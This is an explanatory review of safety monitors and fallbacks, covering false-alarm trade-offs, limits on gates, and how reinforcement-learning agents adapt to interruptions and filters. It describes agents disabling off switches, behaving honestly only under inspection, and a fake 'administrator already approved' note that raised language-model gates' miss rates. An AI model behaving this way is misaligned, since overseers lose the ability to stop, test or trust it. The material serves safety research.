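A monitor may be worth using even if it produces a hundred false triggers for each true one. Suppose a crash does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, and count the harm of one needless stop as one unit. Without the monitor, 100,000 checks lead to 1,000 units of harm on average. With it, they lead to about 110 units, 100 from false stops and 10 from the crashes it still misses. But if a crash does only 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the monitor doubles the total harm, from 50 units to about 100.

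In the classic version of this calculation, from computer security, Axelsson (2000), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network that writes a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten entries each. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector misses nothing. With a rate of one in 100,000, 66% are real. At that lower rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

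Axelsson raises a problem that the cost rule ignores. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. If the fallback is to alert a person, false triggers also cause missed ones, because the person stops responding. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that security researchers still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate needs to be.

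### From checks to hours

A false-positive rate per check is hard to judge without knowing how often the system checks. The braking car checks every half second, or 7,200 times an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it has 7.2 false triggers an hour, or about one every eight minutes, while real danger occurs about once every 14 hours. A drone that checked 50 times a second with the same monitor would have 180 false triggers an hour.

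*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) uses the same conversion in reverse, calculating the average number of checks between false alarms as one divided by the false alarm rate per check. If the car's designers will accept one false stop in 1,000 hours, they need a rate of one in 7.2 million checks, which is 7,200 times lower than 0.1%.

These figures count every false alarm separately, but false alarms tend to come in clusters, because whatever caused one is usually still there at the next check. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested a phone system that listens for people in distress. One volunteer's phone raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours, but only 20 remained after the researchers merged those that came close together. Another phone raised 1,197 in under 14 hours, which merged into 14. If a fallback stays on until someone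 releases it, the merged count better indicates how often it will interrupt the system. If it returns control immediately, each alarm in the cluster may cause another switch.

### Waiting for more evidence

Clusters also limit the most common remedy for false alarms, which is to require persistent evidence. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) defines a simple version in which the alarm fires only if the estimated risk stays above the threshold for κ checks in a row. If errors at different checks are independent, this rule greatly reduces the car's false alarms.

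| Checks in a row | Time between false triggers | Chance of firing at the first opportunity | Trigger distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 minutes | 99% | 50 m |
| 2 | 139 hours | 98% | 60 m |
| 3 | 16 years | 97% | 70 m |

To keep the same protection, designers have to move the trigger 10 m further out for each extra check. Persistence therefore removes false triggers caused by noise but adds some others, because a trigger set further out also fires in cases that would have stayed safe.

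Real errors are rarely independent. If a shadow fools the camera at one check and has a 90% chance of fooling it at the next, requiring two checks in a row removes only 10% of these false triggers. Delays on hospital monitors remove a larger share than this, but a smaller one than if errors were independent. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay halved false alarms in an intensive care unit, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit that recorded 316,688 alarms in a year, a two-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a five-second delay 49%. Patients with defibrillators seem to tolerate a longer wait well. Pooled results from three randomised trials showed lower mortality and no more fainting, though there are case reports of patients whose slower rhythms went undetected and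 led to heart failure.

A better method than counting checks in a row is to add up the evidence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total that rises when a reading fits danger better than normal operation and falls when it doesn't, though never below zero. The trigger fires when the total passes a threshold. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the proof that no method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same frequency of false alarms. When false alarms are rare, that delay is approximately

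ln γ / I

checks, where γ is the average number of checks between false alarms and I is the average evidence in one reading once the danger has begun. For I = 2, a typical reading is about seven times likelier under danger than in normal operation. One false alarm per 1,000 checks then means a delay of about 3.5 checks, and one per million means about 7. A thousandfold drop in false alarms only doubles the delay. For the car, though, doubling it means travelling 69 m instead of 35 m before the brakes come on. The formula also requires designers to know what readings look like under danger, which they often don't.

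*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes for a monitor designed to detect when parts of a simulated network began to influence each other. The monitor made 20 comparisons in each of 151 overlapping time windows. Although the threshold for each comparison was equivalent to about a 1% chance of error, 90% of the runs with no change set off an alarm. Raising the threshold and requiring a longer run of evidence cut this to 10%. With the strictest rule, the monitor missed 18 of 40 real changes before the simulation ended, whereas with the loosest rule it missed none.

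A crash in March 2018 shows how dangerous a delay can be on the road. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. It then delayed braking for one second to check the hazard, a feature Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. It alerted the human operator only after that second had passed.

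Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision, because by then stopping in time required harder braking than the software allowed. Earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, but Uber had not designed the system to brake hard for that purpose alone. The larger failure was that the software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger. A persistence test that seems harmless when the trigger fires early can use up nearly all the remaining time when it fires late.

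### When two situations look alike

Waiting helps only if later readings contain new information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, published in September, prove a limit for any gate that cannot see the true state directly. They consider two possible situations and one action that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Their bound is

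ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the highest acceptable probability that the gate allows something unsafe in the second situation, and β is the probability that it rejects the safe action in the first. δ measures how much the probabilities of the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the readings always distinguish the situations.

Suppose the braking car is 55 m from the obstacle, and the main controller proposes to hold 20 m/s for another half second. This is safe with good brakes on a dry road, where the car needs 50 m, but unsafe on a wet road, where it needs 60 m. Suppose also that the car can barely distinguish wet from dry, with δ = 0.1. If both were equally likely, the best possible guess would be right 55% of the time. The designers want at most a 1% chance of allowing the action on a wet road, so ᾱ = 0.01. Then β must be at least 1 − 0.01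 − 0.1 = 0.89, which means that on a dry road the gate must reject this safe action at least 89% of the time.

The proof starts with the wet road, where the gate allows the action with a probability of at most 0.01. Going from wet to dry changes the probability of any set of readings by at most 0.1, so on the dry road the gate allows the action with a probability of at most 0.11. The same limit applies to any algorithm that uses these readings, however good it is. To reduce β to 5% with the same ᾱ, the car would need sensors with δ of at least 0.94.

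The bound applies to only one action, so the gate may still be able to allow others. If the controller proposes gentle braking at 2 m/s² instead, the car needs 45.85 m on the dry road and just under 55 m on the wet one. The gate can allow this without knowing which road the car is on. Designers may also be able to rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example if a robot works only in a dry warehouse. If neither option is available, the gate has to hand over to the fallback.

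More readings can increase δ, but often slowly. Wan and colleagues show that for sensors with Gaussian noise, δ grows at most with the square root of the number of readings. If the average readings on wet and dry roads differ by a tenth of the noise in one reading, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and 0.5 after 100. Reaching 0.94 takes at least 354 readings. If the sensors carry no information about grip, δ stays at 0 regardless of the number of readings.

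A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), adds that telling two particular cases apart can be easier than certifying an action. Suppose stopping distance depends on tyre grip and brake pad wear, and the car can measure only grip. With enough readings, it can reliably tell a low-grip case from a high-grip one. But it can never certify an action whose safety also depends on the pads, because they could be in any condition.

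Ray reaches a related result for language-model gates. For a single decision, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and no combination of models that use the same information can do better. Ray scored 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. With its threshold set to guarantee at most 10% misses, Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a 5% limit, all 23 models blocked everything. That result reflects the small sample as much as the models, because the method cannot certify 5% for any model with only 17 or 18 attacks to set the threshold on.

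### Ten tries at a 5% gate

A gate may also test many proposals before one goes through. A planner built on a language model can simply try again after a rejection, or produce ten plans and use whichever passes. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly admits any given unsafe action with a probability of 5%. If a planner submits k unsafe actions and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

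1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This probability is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50, even if the planner isn't malicious and knows nothing about the gate. These figures assume that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate makes the same error on every candidate, the probability stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, the probabilities add up to 50% for 10 candidates and 100% for 20.

Wan and colleagues solve this by certifying the whole set of allowed actions at once. The gate first estimates the state, with a margin of error, and then allows only actions that are safe in every state within that margin. For example, if it establishes with 95% confidence that full braking gives between 4 and 5 m/s², it allows only actions that are safe at 4. If the true value lies in that range, every allowed action is safe, and the planner can submit 50 proposals or 5,000 without increasing the risk. The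 5% chance of error applies once, to the estimate, instead of to each proposal. The drawback is extra false triggers when the brakes are good.

A 5% risk at every step would still be far too high for a car that makes 7,200 decisions an hour. Wan and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the risks of individual steps add up over the whole run. They recommend an estimate that is valid for the entire run. Suppose the probability that this estimate fails at any point in the run is at most Γ (a different quantity from Ray's Γ), and the gate then applies a fixed calculation with no further chance of error. The probability of a safety violation is then at most Γ + η, where η is the remaining risk in the safety case that engineers prepared before the system went into use. If Γ is 1% and η is 0.1%, the limit for the whole run is 1.1%.

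This guarantee holds for any planner, even one that someone replaces halfway through the run, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The planner cannot reach the controls except through the gate.
- The planner cannot talk the gate into a weaker check, for instance by reporting high confidence.
- The fallback works from every state in which the system might need it, apart from the risk already counted in η.
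- The estimate stays valid whatever the planner does.
- There is only one gate between the planner and the machine.

The Simplex proof is the special case of this one in which the gate has perfect information about the state and receives one proposal per cycle. Neither proof bounds how often the fallback starts.

### Errors that someone chooses

All the false-trigger rates above are averages over ordinary inputs. A rate of 0.1% means about one harmless input in 1,000 sets off the trigger. Someone who wants to cause a fallback needs only one such input. If they can test inputs in private, they can expect to find one after about 1,000 random tries, and sooner if they know what the monitor reacts to. If the monitor always responds the same way to the same input, they can reuse that input as often as they like. The adversarial inputs for the microgrid's neural network were rarer still, but anyone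 who knew them could have made it fail at will when it ran alone.

Ray works this out formally for missed triggers. Designers usually set a threshold using a sample of past cases, which is valid only if future cases come from the same source. Ray's attacker breaks that assumption by changing what the monitor reads, within a fixed limit, without changing the action. If the designers have bounded the risk over a task of H steps at r, and the attacker can raise the probability of a miss at each step by up to m, the bound rises to r + H × m. When r is 5%, m is 10% and H is 10, the bound is 105%, which guarantees nothing. In an experiment, adding a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

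Ray's attacker wants to get past the gate, but the same argument should apply to one who wants to set it off. If an attacker can push the score of a harmless input over the threshold, the measured false-trigger rate does not limit how often that happens. Designers would need a proven limit on how far anyone can move the score, and would have to raise the threshold by that much. The monitor would then miss more real dangers. The guarantee from Wan and colleagues doesn't protect against this attack either, because it accounts for a hostile planner but not for false sensor readings, and it doesn't count needless fallbacks as failures.

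Persistence tests are also much less useful against an attacker. Requiring two checks in a row reduced the car's random false triggers a thousandfold because independent errors rarely repeat. But a person who holds a misleading sign in front of the camera for one second triggers the fallback every time. Voting among redundant sensors has a similar weakness if one sign can fool them all.

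## What theory predicts a learning agent will do about its fallback

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. If a fallback changes those rewards, the agent will adapt its behaviour to the fallback. The rates of false and missed triggers that engineers measured before training may then no longer be accurate.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns it more reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The shutdowns reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

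Training behind a fallback can have four outcomes:

- The agent becomes safer. It stops doing the dangerous things that set off the trigger, and would also behave well without the fallback.
- The agent avoids states where the trigger fires, or acts in ways the monitor doesn't detect, whether or not this reduces the danger.
- The agent ignores the trigger. It behaves as if the fallback did not exist, and the fallback keeps interrupting it.
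- The agent leans on the fallback. It takes risks that the fallback corrects, and does badly if someone removes the fallback.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for completing a short route and 7 for completing a long one. On the short route, a fallback stops the robot on a fraction p of its trips, and it gets no reward for those trips. The average reward on the short route is then 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 7 when p exceeds 0.3. A learner that values each route by the rewards it actually receives switches to the long route when p exceeds 0.3. A learner that values each route as if the fallback never stopped it compares 10 with 7 whatever p is, so it stays on the short route. If p is 0.5, it averages 5 per trip, 2 less than it would on the long route.

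Whether switching is an improvement depends on why the trigger fires. If children often run into the short route, switching makes the robot safer. If a harmless shadow on the camera image sets off the trigger there, the robot gives up a good route without becoming any safer. The robot learns the same behaviour in both cases because the rewards are identical.

Now suppose the fallback steers the robot around the hazard and completes the delivery late, for a reward of 8. The short route then averages 10 − 2p, which is always more than 7, so the robot takes it no matter how dangerous it is. With p at 0.5, it averages 9 per trip. Without the fallback, each hazard would become a crash with a reward of −100, and the same route would average −45. If the fallback's reward were 12, the robot would do best by setting off the trigger on purpose. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI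 agents, notes that reinforcement learners can learn either to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

### What a penalty teaches

Designers can discourage risky behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the trigger fires. If p is 0.2, the short route yields an average reward of 8, and a penalty of 6 per trigger reduces this to 6.8. The robot then prefers the long route.

But the robot is penalized only when the monitor detects something. Let h be the probability that the robot behaves dangerously on a trip, and d the probability that the monitor detects it. With no false triggers, the average penalty per trip is 6 × h × d. The robot can halve this by behaving dangerously half as often or by being detected half as often.

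| Robot's behaviour | Average penalty per trip | Undetected dangers per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Original (h = 0.2, d = 0.9) | 1.08 | 20 |
| Dangerous half as often | 0.54 | 10 |
| Detected half as often | 0.54 | 110 |

Both changes reduce the robot's penalty equally, although one halves the undetected dangers and the other multiplies them by more than five. The reward favours the safer robot only if the designers included the harm from accidents in it. Raising the penalty strengthens the incentive for both changes.

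*The Law of Stop* cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command". The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong try to make the agent ignore interruptions. They assume that the reward correctly describes the task, so they treat any change that interruptions cause in what the agent learns as a bias. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with another, such as "stop" or "step back from the cliff". When the condition for an interruption holds, the replacement happens with probability θ.

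An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. More exactly, for every interruption condition and every replacement policy, there must be a schedule that raises θ towards 1 while the agent's own policy approaches the policy that would be best without interruptions.

The probability θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. One of the paper's schedules allows θ = 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. The stop then fails 10% of the time on the 100th visit and 1% of the time on the 10,000th. If the trigger fires on every visit, about 200 of the first 10,000 stops fail. Those failures may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. They also invalidate the Simplex proof, which requires the fallback to work in every cycle.

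Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, and Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there.

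When the delivery robot turns onto the short route, it can continue, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. If the fallback makes it stop half the time and we ignore the discount, Q-learning's target for turning onto the route is always 10, because it uses the value of the better action, continuing. Sarsa's target is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, an average of 5. Q-learning therefore keeps the short route, and Sarsa switches to the long one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by calculating its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action it took.

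This result depends on how the system records an interruption. If it records that the robot stopped and earned 0, Q-learning's estimate for continuing stays at 10. If it records that the robot continued and earned 0, the estimate falls to 5, and Q-learning also switches to the long route.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker version, in which the bias disappears only on average over time, for an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. High capability therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

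### Algorithm by algorithm

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a wider class of interventions. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of each reward and next state. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is actually taken in state s if the agent's policy is π. Because this function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

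An agent can get around such a supervisor in two ways. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. The paper calls the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't intervene now, for example by looking harmless during an inspection. The incentive to do this is called an adversarial policy incentive.

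In one example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

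| Learner | Choice | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Not reached | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 3 |
| Honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Honest | Honest | 2 |

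The rewards leave out a 10% chance that the environment reverses the agent's choice. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, and both learn the policy that would be best without a supervisor. Virtual Sarsa, like the repaired version of Sarsa, calculates its target from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, so it takes account of future interventions but not of one in the current step. It therefore avoids the supervised task but doesn't learn to behave honestly. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward. They have both incentives, and here they produce an agent that behaves well only when tested.

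Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated failures show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. But an agent that ignores interventions also ignores damage to itself. In another test, a robot could drink whisky for a small reward, which made many of its later moves random. The algorithms that avoided the whisky were the same ones that disabled the off switch.

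*Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same kind of problem causally, finds that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore how others override its decisions. Designers who choose between agents by reward alone will therefore tend to pick those that take the supervisor into account.

### The case for training behind a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result. It treats a safety filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns about the filter as it would learn about a wall. The filter is perfect, or least restrictive, meaning it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The recoverable set in Simplex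 may be smaller, because it depends on one baseline controller.

The theorem states that the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. It also states that the policy the algorithm converges to, run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that is always safe.

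Suppose a robot can cut across a busy road, which is worth 10 but unsafe, use a crossing, which is safe and worth 7, or wait, which is safe and worth 4. If the filter replaces cutting across with waiting, proposing the three actions yields 4, 7 and 4, so the agent learns to use the crossing, which is also the best safe choice. The same reasoning proves the general case. A perfect filter allows exactly the safe actions, so in every state the highest value the agent can reach through the filter is the highest value of any safe action. The problem with the filter therefore has the same optimal value as the problem restricted to safe actions.

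Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- every training run starts in the safe set;
- the environment and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change;
- the learning algorithm converges, which usually requires enough exploration;
- the same filter runs after training.

### When the filter is not perfect

If the filter is over-cautious, the agent may stay safe but collect less reward. For example, a filter that always blocks a harmless short route reduces the delivery robot's reward by 3 per trip. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves an upper limit on this loss for a related method that penalises every intervention. The loss is at most about 2P times the largest possible total reward, where P is roughly the probability that the best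 policy would set off the trigger during a run. If P is 1%, the agent loses at most about 2% of that reward, plus any loss from imperfect training.

Oh's definition counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading out of the safe set, so where every action carries a tiny risk, a filter may have to block most of them. Designers may prefer to accept a small risk, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that sometimes no filter can both guarantee the chosen limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In the paper's example, an agent ends up in state A or state B with equal probability, and each state offers one harmless action and one that always leads to failure. If the designers accept a 50% risk of failure, a policy that takes the bad action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails.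 The filter's decision depends only on the state the agent reached, not on what the agent would have done in the other one. To guarantee the limit, it therefore has to block the bad action in at least one state, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the bad action only there.

A mistaken filter is more dangerous, because an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. Suppose a filter wrongly allows one dangerous action in 1,000, and one of these gives a reward of 10 while the best safe action gives 7. If the reward does not include the damage, an agent that discovers this action will learn to take it whenever it can. Even a small systematic error can matter over a long run. Wagener and colleagues prove a safety bound in which an error in the estimated danger of each step is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can add 0.1 to the bound on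 the probability of harm. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee doesn't cover approximate filters.

Changing the filter can suddenly make a trained agent perform worse. Suppose the original filter replaces cutting across the road with using the crossing. Both proposals then lead to a reward of 7, so the agent may learn to propose either. If engineers later install a filter that replaces cutting across with waiting, an agent that always proposes the crossing still gets 7, but one that always proposes cutting across gets 4. A human supervisor who becomes stricter after each mistake also breaks the assumption that the response depends only on the current state and action.

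If the filter is absent at deployment, the agent that proposes cutting across will do it. The theorem does not prevent training from producing such an agent. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. A filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. In the earlier braking example, the filter required braking at 5 m/s² when the car was 40 m from the obstacle. Proposals to accelerate at 2 m/s² and to brake at 3 m/s² would both become braking at 5, so the agent gets no signal that braking at 3 is closer to safe.

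A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. Accelerating at 2 needs a correction of 7 and incurs a penalty of 49, while braking at 3 needs a correction of 2 and incurs a penalty of 4. This encourages the agent to propose safer actions, but it also changes what the agent optimises, so the agent may give up some reward to stay further from the limit.

Wagener and colleagues designed their method for agents that will run without the fallback. Once the trigger fires, the agent receives a penalty of 1 and can earn nothing more in that training run. If the agent always has an action that doesn't set off the trigger, every optimal policy avoids it. Such a policy is also nearly as safe on its own as the backup policy, provided the trigger estimates danger accurately. If the agent can reach a state where every action sets off the trigger, the rewards it earns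 on the way may outweigh any finite penalty.

### Where the theories conflict

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn nothing from interruptions, whereas Oh and colleagues want it to learn about the filter. In practice, developers choose between these goals by having the training log record either the executed action, for safe interruptibility, or the action the agent proposed, for training behind a filter.

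Much of the worry about avoidance concerns cases that the filter theorem excludes. For example, a robot that disables its off switch can prevent people from stopping it later, but the theorem assumes that no action can disable the filter. Avoiding a perfect filter is also harmless. It intervenes whenever an action is unsafe, and only then, so an agent that never sets it off proposes only safe actions.

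The theorem doesn't cover fallbacks that the agent can refuse, either. If shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever and continuing gives more, an agent that only maximises expected reward will not choose to shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops this kind of case into a general impossibility result.

The conflict arises when some of a trigger's stops are justified and others are false alarms. Suppose the fallback stops the delivery robot on half its trips along the short route. If 10% of all trips are dangerous and the other 40% are false alarms, the short route would yield 9 if only the justified stops occurred, so the robot should take it. If 40% are dangerous and 10% are false alarms, it would yield 6, and the robot should take the long route. A learner that values actual returns takes the long route in both cases, and one that ignores interruptions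 takes the short route in both, so each is right in only one case. To do better, the learner would need information about which stops were justified. The monitor can't provide this when it raises the alarm, but a person who reviews the stops later sometimes can.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bases the trigger on the agent's own forecast instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large loss, −L, possible. When its forecast of future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI. If L is 99 and the agent expects either a reward of 1 forever or a loss of 99 forever, it hands over once it puts the probability of the loss at 2%. Familiar situations have always given high rewards, so the forecast drops mainly in new ones. The agent plans as if it will stay in control, which should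 remove the incentive to avoid handing over.

The mentor also takes over at random, to show the agent strategies it might otherwise miss. The probability that such a period begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that the agent, when acting for itself, never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. But no computer can run this idealised agent exactly. The second guarantee also doesn't cover events that take a long rule to describe, or kinds of accident that a mentor has already caused once.

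## Experiments on agents trained with a fallback

An agent trained with a fallback may behave well because it has become safer, or only because the fallback keeps correcting it. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the fallback is on, so experimenters have to test the agent with it off. They usually do this in simulation, where a crash does no damage.

### 880 agents, with the fallback on and off

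Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic version of this comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups. Agents in the same set-up differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, it had to dock one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions or three. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres away and had to get within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The main safety rule was a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

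The researchers tried two Simplex designs and two safety filters as fallbacks in the docking tasks. One of each used a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller during the run. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the fallback and 100 times without it.

The table gives the share of docking attempts that succeeded. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and the fallback was the Simplex design that simulates ahead.

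| How the agents trained | 2D, fallback on | 2D, fallback off | 3D, fallback on | 3D, fallback off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fallback | 92% | 34% | 50% | 44% |
| With the fallback and a penalty for triggering it | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Without the fallback | 73% | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| Without the fallback, but with a penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 81% | 79% |

Hamilton and colleagues interpret the drop from 92% to 34% as learned dependence. Penalised agents had a smaller drop in two dimensions, from 73% to 46%, and did about equally well either way in three dimensions.

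However, the agents that trained without a fallback had a similar drop in two dimensions, from 73% with the fallback to 27% without it. They can't have learned to rely on something they had never encountered. They were bad at keeping to the speed limit, and the fallback helped them when it was there. Without the fallback, the agents that had trained with it did slightly better, at 34%. So the on–off comparison shows that an agent needs the fallback, but not that training with it caused the need.

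The results for one safety filter, which uses a precomputed safe set, are better evidence that training with a filter can make agents perform worse without it. In the two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with this filter docked in 96% of attempts when it was on and 23% when it was off. Agents trained without the filter docked in 37% of attempts when it was off. But with only ten agents in each group, the difference of 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

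The agents trained without a fallback, but with a penalty for speeding, did well in both tests. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than a fallback during training. That advice is useful for simulations, but an agent on a real spacecraft can't learn the speed limit by breaking it thousands of times.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the docking experiment, an agent gained 1 for docking and lost 0.001 for each step on which the fallback intervened. The penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step, at least a hundred times as much. The agents without the intervention penalty triggered the fallback on about 137 steps per attempt in two dimensions, which would have reduced their reward by only about 0.14. The penalised agents may have remained dependent on the fallback because the penalty for triggering it was so small.

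Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to later work. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied it for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to follow a figure-eight path. They kept the drone within limits on position, speed and tilt. The allowed area was 5% smaller than the path, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would leave it. The penalty was a weight times the square of the filter's correction. The highest possible total reward was 250.

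| Weight of the penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The four groups performed almost the same with the filter on, but without it the agents with a small penalty could hardly fly the path. A developer who tested only with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, the best setting in that test, and get an agent that loses 85% of its return if the filter fails.

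A larger penalty removed most of this dependence, but every group still broke the limits when it flew without the filter, although the groups with larger penalties did so less often. The results at a weight of 10 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50 for an average of 211.

Agents trained without a filter can also do worse when one is added, though the effect is milder than dependence. Those trained with neither a filter nor a penalty had a return of 222 on their own and 200 with the filter added. They had learned to follow the path outside the permitted area, and the filter stopped them.

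### Seeds and algorithms

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that chance determines whether an agent becomes dependent, because the outcome varies with the seed. They cite the larger standard deviations in the groups that became dependent, but for success rates these are not evidence of variation between seeds. A yes-or-no result that averages 34% has a standard deviation of 0.47 whether every agent docks a third of the time or a third of the agents always dock. The conclusion is still plausible, since the seed often determines whether reinforcement learning works at all. If so, three unusual agents out of ten could account for the difference between 73% and 46%.

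They also report that dependence was less common with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored as well as new experience and favours actions it has rarely tried. But the SAC agents almost never docked, with a best success rate of 11% in any set-up, so they had little success to lose. The researchers suggest that one reason is that the reward was designed with PPO in mind. Judged by safety, the SAC agents needed the fallback at least as much. In two dimensions, SAC agents trained without a penalty behind the Simplex design that simulates ahead broke the speed limit on 357 steps per attempt when the fallback was off, compared with 148 for PPO agents.

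The pendulum task was too easy to give a conclusive result. Both algorithms kept the pendulum upright in nearly every run, with or without the fallback, and most PPO agents never triggered the fallback. PPO agents failed in only one pendulum set-up, because of a problem with the training log.

### Whose action the agent learns from

In the failed pendulum set-up, the training log recorded the action the machine carried out, not the one the agent proposed. Agents trained this way kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps without the fallback. In the docking tasks, PPO agents trained on this kind of log succeeded in at most 3% of attempts with the fallback and never without it.

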